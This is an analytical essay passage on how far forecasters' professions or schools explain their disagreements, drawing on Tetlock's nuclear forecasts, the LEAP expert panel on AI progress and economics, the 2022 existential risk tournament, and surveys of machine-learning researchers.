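Tetlock and colleagues think the forecasts support Solingen. But the non-specialists also gave higher probabilities to the last group, which neorealists don't single out, and lower ones to Pakistan, North Korea and India, where neorealists would expect a bomb. Lack of knowledge would produce the same pattern, because people who can't tell likely cases from unlikely ones give both probabilities closer to the middle.

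The exercise has serious limits. The researchers selected questions because skill might show on them, the samples were very small, and participants had about a minute per country. Participants could also answer only in steps of ten percentage points, so a forecaster who thought the risk was 4% had to choose between 0% and 10%.

Theory was much more strongly connected to forecasts of nuclear war. In 1997, participants also gave the probability that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years. They then rated nuclear deterrence on a scale from extremely fragile to extremely robust. Those who thought it fragile gave higher probabilities of war. Squaring the correlation between the two answers gives the fraction of the variance in forecasts associated with views on deterrence, which is comparable to a between-school share.

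| Years ahead | Average forecast, nuclear specialists | Average forecast, others | Variance that goes with views on deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 13% | 30% |
| 25 | 11% | 18% | 46% |
| 50 | 29% | 30% | 52% |
| 100 | 40% | 42% | 59% |

These shares are far larger than any reasonable estimate of how much disagreement party explains in growth forecasts, or school explains in the 2014 poll on Ukraine. But with only 34 people, the true share for the 100-year forecasts could be anywhere from about a third to three-quarters. Believing that deterrence is fragile is also close to believing that nuclear war is likely, so some connection was inevitable. Part of the increase over time may come from the coarse answer scale, which hid differences between people when the probabilities were low.

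People's views on deterrence did not correlate with their forecasts of which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, though Tetlock and colleagues had expected them to. The noisy-data model of economic forecasts may explain this. Participants knew specific facts about Pakistan's or North Korea's weapons program, but they had to judge deterrence from their general beliefs about how states behave, because nobody had used a nuclear weapon in combat since 1945.

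Specialists and non-specialists gave nearly the same 100-year forecasts, but the two groups seem to have reached them differently. If the risk in each year is *f*, the risk over *T* years is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*, so a 1% annual risk adds up to 63% over a century. The specialists' average forecasts imply an annual risk of about 0.5% over both 10 and 100 years. The non-specialists' imply 1.4% a year over 10 years but only 0.5% over 100, which suggests that many of them didn't raise their forecasts enough for the longer period.

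The specialists also scored better on the 10- and 25-year war forecasts, as did people who thought deterrence was robust, because both groups had given lower probabilities and no war occurred. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if someone had used a nuclear weapon between 1997 and 2007, the specialists' average Brier score would have been 0.85 instead of 0.01 and the others' 0.73 instead of 0.06, so a single event would have reversed the ranking.

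## Do forecasts of AI progress and its economic effects differ by profession?

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) began monthly surveys in June 2025. Its experts disagreed widely about AI progress and its economic effects, but their professions explained hardly any of the disagreement. The institute used the panel to test whether, as people often assume, economists doubt AI will change much soon and the people who build it expect a great deal.

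### Who is on the panel

Murphy and colleagues tried to recruit the experts policymakers would be most likely to consult. They looked for computer scientists among the most-cited AI researchers and people who had written top-rated conference papers, and for economists among people who publish or speak on the economics of AI. Industry staff came from the teams behind leading models and from well-funded AI companies, and policy researchers came from think tanks. The 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three surveys consisted of 119 policy researchers, 76 computer scientists, 76 industry employees and 68 economists. Superforecasters and members of the public also took part.

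Only about 7% of the roughly 4,000 people on the recruitment lists completed a survey. The rate was 11% among policy researchers and 3.5% among industry staff. Murphy and colleagues gave the four professions equal weight and adjusted the answers to match the original lists on traits such as age, experience and employer. But these adjustments wouldn't necessarily correct the results if industry staff with unusual opinions were more likely to take part.

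The first survey covered AI progress in general, the second covered science, and the third covered adoption and social effects. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes the fourth, which covered AI research itself. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of surveys and can win prizes for accuracy. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, about three times as long as the AI researchers in the 2023 survey spent on theirs.

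For many quantities, panelists gave a middle estimate, a low figure they thought the result had a 25% chance of falling below, and a high figure they thought it had a 25% chance of exceeding. The median expert's middle estimate was that generative AI would assist with 18% of US work hours in 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024. A quarter of the experts said 9% or less, and a quarter said 30% or more.

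### How much do the professions differ?

The first three surveys produced 68 forecasts on which either a higher or a lower answer clearly meant more AI progress. Comparing the six pairs of professions on each forecast gives 408 comparisons. Murphy and colleagues found a statistically significant difference in 32 of them (7.8%), while chance alone would produce about 20.

A single comparison could easily miss a small gap. With about 70 people in each group, it has roughly an 80% chance of detecting a gap of half a standard deviation, which would account for about 6% of the disagreement among members of the two professions. But if gaps that large were common, most of the 408 comparisons would have been significant. Only 7.8% were, which is about what we would expect if the typical gap were less than a tenth of a standard deviation and accounted for less than 1% of the disagreement.

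That estimate is rough because the comparisons overlap. Six of the 68 forecasts, for example, are the same people's answers to the question about self-driving taxis. A few real gaps could also be hidden among many comparisons with no gap.

Superforecasters differed from the experts more often than the professions differed from each other. They predicted significantly less progress than the experts in 26% of the forecasts and more in 4%. For example, the median expert expected self-driving vehicles to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips in 2030, while the median superforecaster expected 8%. This is some evidence that a forecaster's method matters more than their profession. But the typical gap was small. A randomly chosen expert would predict more progress than a randomly chosen superforecaster about 55% of the time.

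The public predicted less progress than the experts in 71% of the forecasts, but this figure exaggerates the gap, because a sample of 1,400 makes even small differences statistically significant. A randomly chosen expert would predict more progress than a randomly chosen member of the public about 58% of the time.

### What the 51/49 split measures

Murphy and colleagues also report that 51% of the total variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between individuals and 49% from each individual's own uncertainty. To calculate this, they fitted a probability curve to each person's three figures, then combined the curves into one. The variance of the combined curve has two parts:

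total variance = average of the individual variances + variance of the individual averages

The first part is large when people give wide ranges, and the second is large when their ranges are centered on different values.

Suppose four panelists forecast the share of work hours that AI will assist. Two expect 10% and two expect 30%, and each panelist's probability distribution has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The average individual variance is 10², or 100. Each panelist's mean forecast is also 10 points from the overall mean of 20%, so the variance between panelists' mean forecasts is 100 too. Half of the total variance therefore comes from disagreement between panelists and half from their individual uncertainty.

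Suppose two of the four are economists and two are computer scientists. If one member of each profession says 10% and the other says 30%, both professions average 20%, and profession explains none of the disagreement. If both economists say 10% and both computer scientists say 30%, profession explains all of it. The split is 50/50 in both cases, so LEAP's 51% doesn't measure how much school affiliation matters. Measuring that requires comparing the professions, and the comparison suggests that the real panel is close to the first case.

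The share of variation in forecasts that came from disagreement differed by question. It was 47% for AI-assisted work hours in 2030 and 59% for AI-discovered drugs' share of new drug sales in 2027. Among the public, disagreement accounted for 63% of the variation across all questions. These figures depend partly on the shape of the fitted curves, because nobody gave estimates for very unlikely outcomes.

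Panelists' written explanations show how they could draw different conclusions from the same record. One expert thought that progress since ChatGPT's release in late 2022 gave no reason to expect rapid progress over the next five years. Another thought the same period had brought immense progress and that highly autonomous systems could follow. The two seem to have started from different priors or models, but on this panel such differences rarely correspond to profession.

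### A question about other people's answers

One of LEAP's most prominent early results was wrongly reported as a probability. The first survey described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI by the end of 2030. In the rapid one, AI completes years of research in days or weeks and outperforms any human software engineer. The first edition of Murphy and colleagues' paper, in November 2025, reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance. But the survey had asked experts to predict what percentage of LEAP panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched what had happened.

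In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal explains that a predicted share of votes is not a probability, a problem another user of the Effective Altruism Forum had already raised. Suppose one panelist is sure that progress will be borderline and that 30% of colleagues will call it rapid. A second sees a 30% chance of a breakthrough that everyone would call rapid, and a 70% chance of progress that nobody would. Both could answer 30%, but the first thinks the rapid scenario has almost no chance of winning the vote.

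The institute corrected the paper, which now says the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. It also agreed to make clear that panelists were choosing the *best-matching* scenario. This matters because someone who expected even less progress than the slow scenario describes would still have had to choose it. People also interpreted the scenarios very differently. The user who first raised the problem thought the slow scenario described something close to human-level AI, while one of the paper's authors said some panelists thought that scenario had already happened.

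The error doesn't weaken the comparison of professions much, because every group answered the same question and most of LEAP's questions took a different form. But asking people to predict a panel's verdict could hide differences between schools. An economist who thinks computer scientists overrate AI might raise their own answer to allow for the computer scientists' votes.

### What would capable AI do to the economy?

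LEAP's early surveys were mostly about what AI will do and who will use it. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) covers the wider US economy. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the researchers surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI professionals (27 from companies and 25 from policy organizations), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and about 3% of the invited experts completed it. The economists who completed it were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers reweighted their answers by experience and region.

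Participants gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, using scenarios like LEAP's. Economists gave the rapid scenario 14% on average, superforecasters 12.6% and the public 18.1%. Everyone then forecast economic growth four times, once taking everything into account and once assuming each of the three scenarios. These are the median forecasts of average annual growth over two five-year periods, first with everything taken into account and then for the rapid scenario:

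| Group | 2025–2029 | 2025–2029 if AI progress is rapid | 2045–2049 | 2045–2049 if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI professionals | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The groups nearly agree about the near future. The widest gap is in the last column, where AI professionals' median is 1.8 points above economists'. An economy growing at 5.3% a year doubles in about 13 years, compared with 20 years at 3.5%. This pattern fits the noisy-data model of economic forecasts, in which priors matter most where data are scarce. Nobody has data on an economy in which AI outperforms people at most tasks, so forecasters have to rely on what they learned in their training about technology and growth.

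The study's published variances allow a rough estimate of how much profession matters. If the forecasts of economists and AI professionals vary more when combined than they do within each group, the extra variance comes from the gap between the groups. For growth in 2025–2029, there is almost none. For 2045–2049, profession accounts for roughly 5–8% of the disagreement between individuals. These figures cover forecasts that took everything into account, and the share might be higher for forecasts that assumed rapid progress.

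Forecasts can differ more between surveys than between professions. The economists in this study expected AI to assist 10.1% of work hours in 2030, while LEAP's median expert expected 18%. LEAP's economists seldom differed from its other experts, so the gap probably comes from who answered or how each survey presented the question.

### Do people disagree about AI or about economics?

Two people's forecasts of economic growth might differ because they disagree about how fast AI will progress or about what it would do to the economy. The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that the disagreement is mainly about AI progress. Karger and colleagues tested this by separating the variance in growth forecasts into four parts.

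Two invented forecasters illustrate the method. Forecaster A gives rapid AI progress a 40% chance and expects 8% growth if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. Forecaster B gives it a 10% chance and expects 6% growth if it happens and 2.4% if it doesn't. Both forecasters' growth forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points if progress is rapid and 0.6 if it isn't.

The average chance of rapid progress is 25%. A supplies four-fifths of that probability (40% of the combined 50%), so the joint growth forecast for rapid progress is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 6, or 7.6%. For slower progress, A supplies two-fifths of the probability and the joint forecast is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 2.4, or 2.24%. The variance that comes from not knowing which scenario will happen is therefore:

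0.25 × 0.75 × (7.6 − 2.24)² = 5.39

There is also variance within each scenario. The forecasters' own uncertainty about growth adds 0.25 × 0.9² + 0.75 × 0.6², or 0.47. Their disagreement about growth adds 0.25 × (0.8 × 0.2 × 2²) + 0.75 × (0.4 × 0.6 × 0.4²), or 0.19. This brings the total variance to 6.05.

Disagreement over the chance of rapid progress accounts for 0.65 of the 5.39. If both forecasters used the joint growth figures of 7.6% and 2.24% but kept their own probabilities, A would expect growth of 4.38% and B 2.78%. Each forecast is 0.80 percentage points from the midpoint, which gives the variance of 0.65. The remaining 4.74 is each forecaster's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen.

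The table gives each part as a share of the total for A and B, and for the economists' actual forecasts of growth in 2025–2029.

| Source of variance | A and B | Economists |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement over how likely rapid progress is | 11% | 0.3% |
| Disagreement over growth within a scenario | 3% | 16.1% |
| Own uncertainty over which scenario will happen | 78% | 4.9% |
| Own uncertainty over growth within a scenario | 8% | 78.7% |

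A and B disagree mainly about AI, but the economists disagree mainly about what AI would do to the economy, as do AI professionals and superforecasters. Disagreement about AI accounts for 0.5% of the variance in each of the latter two groups, while disagreement about its economic effects accounts for 14.3% among AI professionals and 10.8% among superforecasters. In every group, people's own uncertainty accounts for much more of the variance than disagreement does.

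The economists disagreed about AI progress. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a probability of 6.7% or less, and a quarter gave it 20% or more. But they typically expected rapid progress to add only about one percentage point to growth, so raising its probability from 6.7% to 20% would raise a typical economist's growth forecast by little more than 0.1 points. The same change would raise Forecaster A's growth forecast by 0.8 points, because Forecaster A expects rapid progress to add six points.

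The result therefore depends on who took part. Some economists think advanced AI could raise growth to around 30% a year, and disagreement over the pace of AI would matter much more in a sample with many of them. Karger and colleagues also capped growth at 10% when they combined the forecasts, which limits the influence of anyone expecting much faster growth. Cunningham could still be right about the wider public debate, even though he seems to be wrong about these economists.

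The method may also count some disagreement about AI as disagreement about economics. It combines slow and moderate progress into one scenario, although economists differed a good deal over which was more likely. Separating them would probably move only about 1% of the total variance from one kind of disagreement to the other. It is harder to correct for two people who both assume "rapid" progress but imagine different technology, for example with or without capable robots. Karger and colleagues think this had little effect, because participants who departed from the scenario mostly did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in thinking tasks and slower progress in robotics.

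If they are right, faster AI progress alone won't make economists agree. The middle half of their estimates for 2025–2029 widened from 2.0–3.0% when they took everything into account to 2.9–4.5% when they assumed rapid progress.

### The heads of AI companies

In statements collected by Murphy and colleagues, the heads of the leading AI companies predicted much larger changes than either group of experts. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in January 2025 that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. In May he said it could push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Elon Musk, who leads xAI and Tesla, agreed with a social media post that said AI and robots would replace all jobs by 2030. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more cautious about dates but said AI would be ten times bigger than the Industrial Revolution.

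The median LEAP expert expected white-collar employment to grow by 2% between 2025 and the end of 2030, compared with 6.8% if the recent trend continued. On average, the experts gave a 32% chance that by 2040 AI would matter at least as much as the printing press or the Industrial Revolution. In the economic study, economists expected unemployment of 5% in 2030, or 6% if AI progress was rapid. AI professionals expected 8% in 2050 if progress was rapid, which is still below Amodei's range.

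These comparisons are rough, because the company heads were not answering the panels' questions and Amodei said only what *could* happen. They also don't show who is right, since most of the predicted dates haven't arrived and AI has advanced quickly since 2025.

Company heads may have better evidence than outsiders, because they see models before release. They also have a financial interest in high expectations, and people who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to found AI companies. LEAP can't easily separate these explanations. The industry staff it surveyed gave forecasts much like everyone else's, which suggests that working at an AI company doesn't by itself produce views like Amodei's or Musk's. But only 20 of them worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and the low response rate means they may not be typical of their colleagues.

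### What professional labels miss

A profession can contain opposing schools whose forecasts cancel out in its average. LEAP's policy researchers include people from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI, and from the Abundance Institute, which wants governments not to hold back new technology. LEAP also classifies people by their current job, so a computer science professor who moves to an AI company counts as industry staff.

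Belonging to an intellectual community may affect forecasts more than training or employer does. Murphy and colleagues found that 28% of the experts who responded had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of those invited. They used a deliberately broad definition that included past funding and any work focused on AI safety. When they reduced this group's weight to match its share of the experts invited, the overall results hardly changed.

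That is weak evidence that the community makes no difference. If members' forecasts were a full standard deviation higher than everyone else's, membership would account for about 17% of the disagreement, far more than profession seems to. Yet cutting the group's weight from 28% to 12%, its share after the adjustment, would move the overall average by only about a sixth of a standard deviation. Testing whether the community matters requires comparing members' forecasts directly with everyone else's.

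The surveys may also make the schools look more alike, because both gave every participant the same background information and historical figures before asking for a forecast. This helps people answer carefully, but it reduces any differences that come from economists and computer scientists knowing different facts. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their participants may have relied too heavily on the historical data.

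The economists, AI professionals and members of the public made almost identical near-term growth forecasts but differed on policy. A federal job guarantee was supported by 13.7% of the economists, 34.6% of the AI professionals and 57.1% of the public. As with the minimum wage, values probably explain much of that gap.

Murphy and colleagues plan to look for schools of thought by grouping panelists who give similar answers across many questions, whatever their jobs. This could reveal divisions that grouping by profession would miss. But groups formed this way will differ in their forecasts by construction, so a large gap between them would not by itself explain why they disagree. It would be more useful to test whether something known about panelists beforehand, such as their method or community, predicts their group.

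## Do forecasts of AI catastrophe differ by group?

Profession explained very little of the disagreement over AI progress and economic growth. Forecasts of catastrophe show a larger gap, but it is between specialists and superforecasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI specialist's probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was about eight times the median superforecaster's, and four months of debate closed only part of that gap.

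### How the 2022 tournament worked

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats, climate change or existential risk in general. About 500 people had applied, and research assistants judged who counted as an expert and in which field. Ezra Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the experts were in many ways a "convenience sample" of people willing to spend four months on the project.

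Participants first made their forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their forecasts. In the third stage, the organizers merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other. Finally, each team looked at other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Participants explained their reasoning at every stage and wrote more than five million words.

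The organizers offered prizes for both persuasion and accuracy. They paid cash to the participants whose comments and explanations teammates voted most useful. For questions about the next few years, they set money aside to pay accurate forecasters in 2024 and 2030.

A payment due in 2100 would not motivate participants, so the organizers used a method called reciprocal scoring for the long-run questions. Participants gave their own probability, then predicted the superforecasters' and experts' answers, and the organizers rewarded those two predictions. The method assumes that trying to predict a well-informed group's answers makes people think carefully about the question. Karger described an experiment in which 1,500 members of the public answered short-run questions. People whose pay depended on predicting superforecasters' answers were about as accurate as people whose pay depended on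 the outcomes, and both groups did better than people with no incentive.

But the tournament's best-known figures are the participants' own probabilities, and the tournament did not pay them for the accuracy of these. The incentives could have improved those figures only indirectly, by making people think harder about the question.

### What the groups forecast

The tournament counted AI as having caused extinction if it killed everyone or left fewer than 5,000 people alive. These are the median forecasts for 2100, with each group of specialists answering on its own subject:

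| Outcome by 2100 | Specialists | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe (over 10% of people die within five years) | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |
| Extinction caused by nuclear weapons | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7.4 |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid | 0.004% | about 0.004% | 1 |

The specialists gave higher figures for AI and nuclear weapons but not for natural causes. Karger had thought that experts might be worse at judging small probabilities, which would have made their forecasts too high on every subject. The agreement about natural causes is evidence against that. Geological and astronomical records give a base rate for asteroid strikes, so people who look it up should arrive at similar numbers whatever their school, but there is no base rate for extinction by AI.

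Measured in log-odds, the gap between specialists' and superforecasters' forecasts of extinction was almost the same for AI (2.1) as for nuclear weapons (2.0), although in percentage points it was more than five times as large for AI. The same factor may therefore separate both groups of specialists from superforecasters. One possible cause is that people who choose to study a danger already think it is serious.

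The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* also reports that people who gave high probabilities of catastrophe from AI tended to give high ones for nuclear weapons and biological threats. Karger suggested that participants might disagree about how fragile the world is. They might also think that AI makes other dangers worse, for example by helping someone design a pathogen. In either case, some of the disagreement over AI risk isn't specifically about AI.

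The ratio between the groups' forecasts also depended heavily on the date. For AI-caused extinction by 2030, AI experts gave 0.02% and superforecasters 0.0001%, a ratio of 200. By 2050 the figures were 1.1% and 0.03%, a ratio of about 37, and by 2100 the ratio was 8. Superforecasters put nearly all of their probability of extinction late in the century. Quoting only the 2100 figures therefore understates the disagreement about the next few decades, if disagreement is measured as a ratio.

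### The spread within each group

People in the same group disagreed far more than the medians suggest. Among superforecasters, the highest estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero estimate. Two of the 29 AI experts who answered gave estimates far from the rest. The other 27 estimates were spread fairly evenly, on a logarithmic scale, from about 0.1% to near certainty.

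If AI experts and superforecasters are treated as the two schools, school affiliation probably accounts for roughly 5% to 17% of the variance in their forecasts, measured in powers of ten. The two groups' medians are about 0.9 powers of ten apart. If the groups have equal weight and their averages are as far apart as their medians, the gap adds 0.45², or 0.20, to the variance. With a standard deviation of one power of ten within each group, school accounts for 0.20/1.20, or 17%, of the total. With a standard deviation of two powers of ten, it accounts for 0.20/4.20, or 5%.

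The upper limit is similar when calculated from raw probabilities. A group whose forecasts are spread evenly from 0.1% to 100% on a logarithmic scale has a mean of about 14% and a standard deviation of about 23 percentage points. Even if every superforecaster had answered 0.38%, the difference between the two groups' averages would account for about 16% of the variance. Any disagreement among the superforecasters would lower that share.

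If this many people were sorted into two groups at random, group membership would account for about 1% of the disagreement, so the difference between the schools is very likely real. The share associated with school is larger than the effect of profession on LEAP's forecasts of AI progress, but much smaller than the share of disagreement about nuclear war associated with people's views on deterrence. If you know someone is a superforecaster, you can predict which way their forecast is likely to lean, but most of the disagreement remains unexplained.

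### Four months of debate

Between the first stage and the last, the AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap shrank by more than half in percentage points, from 5.5 to 2.6, but by only about 18% in log-odds, from 2.5 to 2.1.

The superforecasters' median fell, but it should have risen if each side had persuaded the other. Karger thought the experts might have responded to arguments or to news during the tournament, such as growing attention to AI safety. The change was statistically significant by a conventional test, but that test treated the forecasts as independent even though the forecasters had spent months talking to one another. Overall, Karger judged that persuasion was "largely a wash".

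Some of the exchanges show why. An expert would cite the philosopher Toby Ord's published estimate as the basis for a forecast, and a superforecaster would reply that one philosopher's opinion wasn't evidence. Neither had anything more to add. The expert was deferring to someone the superforecaster had no reason to trust, so naming the source could not make the number more convincing. On other questions, people changed their forecasts when teammates pointed out facts they had forgotten.

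Karger and colleagues argue that the lack of movement in forecasts would be puzzling if participants were Bayesians weighing evidence about the distant future. It would be less puzzling, they argue, if participants were looking for evidence that confirmed their views and had little fear of soon being proved wrong. The first claim is too strong, because Bayesians with different priors can share everything they know and still disagree. The second has better support. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, where the answers would soon be known. They also overestimated how worried other participants were about the long run, much as climate scientists who expected extreme warming thought their colleagues did too.

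Yet a sincere and careful forecaster could also give ordinary short-run forecasts and extreme long-run ones if the danger comes from AI systems that don't exist yet. The overestimates are harder to explain that way. They suggest that the most worried participants still didn't know what the other side believed after months of discussion.

The tournament's format may partly explain why the gap didn't close. Participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement complained of slow written exchanges on an online platform. One recalled waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting most of the question in the meantime. Another had wanted live calls to discuss the disagreements in depth. The institute did not require participants to meet, and nobody helped pairs of opponents find the point where they differed. The tournament is therefore good evidence that ordinary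 online debate doesn't close the gap, but weaker evidence that nothing could.

In both groups, the people who did best on reciprocal scoring, which tested how well they predicted others' answers, gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction. This favors the superforecasters' lower forecasts if skill at predicting people goes with skill at predicting events. But the superforecasters were better than the experts only at predicting other superforecasters, not at predicting experts. They belong to a fairly small community whose members often discuss forecasts with one another. People also tend to assume that others think as they do, so anyone with a low estimate would have predicted the superforecasters' low estimates well without any particular skill.

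The Forecasting Research Institute found that experts and superforecasters had nearly identical scores on early questions in the experts' own fields, so accuracy on those questions does not show which group to believe.

### Who took part

The experts and superforecasters also differed in their ties to effective altruism. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Since that community has long treated AI as a leading danger, critics of the tournament suspect that ties to it explain part of the gap between the two groups' forecasts.

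The groups' membership rates differ by 33 percentage points, and their forecasts of AI extinction differ by 2.1 in log-odds. For membership to explain the whole gap in forecasts, members would need to be about 6.3 higher in log-odds than non-members with the same expertise, or more than 500 times as high in odds. That seems too large, so the community probably explains only part of the gap. The calculation is crude because the 42% membership rate covers experts on every subject, and the rate among AI experts may have been higher. Attending one meetup is also a poor measure of how much a community has shaped someone's views.

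Other kinds of selection could have raised or lowered a group's forecasts. Karger pointed out that the most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to join. Three superforecasters told him they declined because they thought the experts were wrong about the danger and didn't expect to enjoy the exercise. Both absences would make the gap between experts and superforecasters smaller in the tournament than in the wider world.

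Dropout also complicates the comparison between groups. According to a comment on the institute's announcement, 51% of the experts left before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The commenter suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas, and therefore to arguments for AI catastrophe. Superforecasters are used to long forecasting contests, so staying would not have selected for the same trait among them. The organizers could test this by giving both groups a personality questionnaire, or by running the tournament with academics who study unrelated subjects.

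### Surveys of machine-learning researchers

The survey by Grace and colleagues avoids some of these problems because it was much larger and few of its respondents had a special interest in AI risk. Its median forecast for extinction or severe disempowerment was 5%, close to the tournament experts' 3% for extinction alone, even though the survey respondents spent minutes on the subject and the experts spent months.

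Individual answers also varied widely around the median. DailyAI reported that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. Among those who expected AI to do more harm than good overall, 59% gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely good outcome. Machine-learning researchers evidently do not share a single view to compare with that of economists or superforecasters.

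Small changes in wording affected the answers. The organizers randomly gave each author one of three versions of the extinction question. The first asked about "future AI advances" in general, the second asked only about humans being unable to control advanced AI, and the third set a 100-year limit. The general version and the 100-year version both had a median of 5%, although the general version had no time limit. The loss-of-control version had a median of 10%, which is inconsistent with the lower general figure because loss of control is only one way AI advances could cause extinction. Because assignment was random, the difference must come mainly from the wording, perhaps because naming a mechanism made the disaster easier to imagine.

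A twofold difference caused by a few words is large compared with the differences the survey found between groups of researchers. AI Impacts reports that the median probability was at least 5% among people who had studied in the United States, Europe or Asia, and in both industry and academia. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia had a higher median than the rest and expected human-level machines sooner. Women expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. Researchers who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave similar or somewhat higher probabilities than those who had not. The overall median hardly changed between 2016 and 2023, although AI became much more capable and the survey gained many more respondents.

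### The dispute over who answers

Thomas Dietterich complained that the questions were written from an existential-risk perspective. Part of his complaint, he told Scientific American, was that some questions required respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform humans at every task, which not every researcher accepts. That is a fair objection to those questions, but it doesn't apply to the general extinction question, which covered future AI advances without specifying how capable AI would become.

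Skeptical researchers might also leave the survey, so that only worried ones remain. AI Impacts has strong evidence against this for people who had started answering. About 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, and respondents answered an average of 96% of the ordinary questions they saw. AI Impacts also calculated that if everyone who dropped out or skipped the question had been among the least worried, the true median would lie at about the 45th percentile of the recorded answers, which was still 5%.

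The organizers showed most questions to only a random subset of respondents. Critics who looked only at the number of answers to each question mistakenly thought that many people had skipped the ones about extinction. Half of the respondents saw questions about everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before any mention of extinction.

The reply is weaker for the 85% of invited researchers who never took part. If 55% of respondents put the risk at 5% or more, the lowest share the worst-case calculation allows, the median for everyone invited would fall below 5% if the share among non-respondents were 49% or less, only six points lower. The exact figure of 5% is therefore sensitive to non-response. The broader finding is less sensitive, because the median would fall below 1% only if more than half of the non-respondents put the risk that low.

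AI Impacts has some evidence about who did not respond to its surveys. Women took part at about two-thirds of the average rate, but they made up only about a tenth of the researchers invited. People who had studied in Asia were also less likely to respond, and since they tended to be more worried, a representative sample might have given a higher median. Neither comparison can show whether researchers stayed away because of their opinions. Of the 12 people who gave a reason for declining the 2024 survey, two said they wanted to prevent the effects they expected such surveys to have.

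Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected that the survey drew on machine-learning venues and left out the main conferences on AI ethics. A higher response rate would not fix this omission. Some AI ethics researchers think talk of extinction distracts from discrimination and other present harms. The survey therefore describes the machine-learning school of AI research well but provides little information about the ethics school. Grace defended the survey's focus on existential risk, saying that researchers' views on it deserve at least one survey.

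### When 2% means one in 30 million

Taking these figures at face value assumes that people mean the small numbers they write down. The tournament's organizers tested this on several hundred members of the public. The median answers were 2% for extinction caused by AI by 2100 and 5% for extinction from any cause. They then gave the same people examples of rare events, such as a one-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The medians fell to one in 30 million for AI and one in 15 million for all causes.

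The change in format lowered the AI forecast by a factor of 600,000, far more than the eightfold gap between AI experts and superforecasters. But the new answers may be no better than the old ones. When the organizers removed the rarest examples, several people chose the lowest number still on the list. They may have meant only that extinction was extremely unlikely, and chosen a number that seemed to express that.

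AI Impacts doubts that the same problem explains its survey's 5%. A researcher who meant one in a million and wanted to enter a whole number would have chosen 0% or 1%. Many others gave 10% or more, and it would be odd if they meant what they wrote while everyone who answered near 5% meant a minuscule probability. Researchers who had thought hard about the subject should also have come across better comparisons, yet they did not give lower figures.

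These are good reasons to think that specialists are less sensitive to format than the public, but by 2024 nobody had repeated the test on the tournament's experts or superforecasters. Sensitivity to format matters for comparing schools because superforecasters practice with small probabilities and most AI researchers do not. Two people who both think AI extinction is "very unlikely" could write 0.3% and 3% without disagreeing about AI. Both groups put the risk of natural extinction at 0.004%, which counts against this explanation. However, published estimates existed for that question, so participants did not have to turn a vague feeling into a number.

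### New forecasts in 2026

LEAP returned to catastrophe in its ninth survey, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the experts' median probabilities of an AI-related catastrophe, defined as in 2022. Each expert answered once on the assumption of slow AI progress to 2030 and once on the assumption of rapid progress:

| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
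|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The median expert attributed about 30% of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is slow, and about 67% if it is rapid. In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Experts on both sides thought faster progress was more dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective measures before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

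The 10% and the 12% from 2022 come from different questions put to different groups, so the gap between them doesn't show that experts have become slightly less worried. The 2022 figure took every possible rate of progress into account and came from AI specialists, while LEAP's experts include economists and policy researchers. Assumptions about progress can change forecasts a great deal. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters' median forecast for extinction by 2100 was 0.225% for extinction caused by AI, and 1% for extinction from any cause assuming that human-level AI arrives by 2070. Among the experts who replied, the medians were 2% and 6%.

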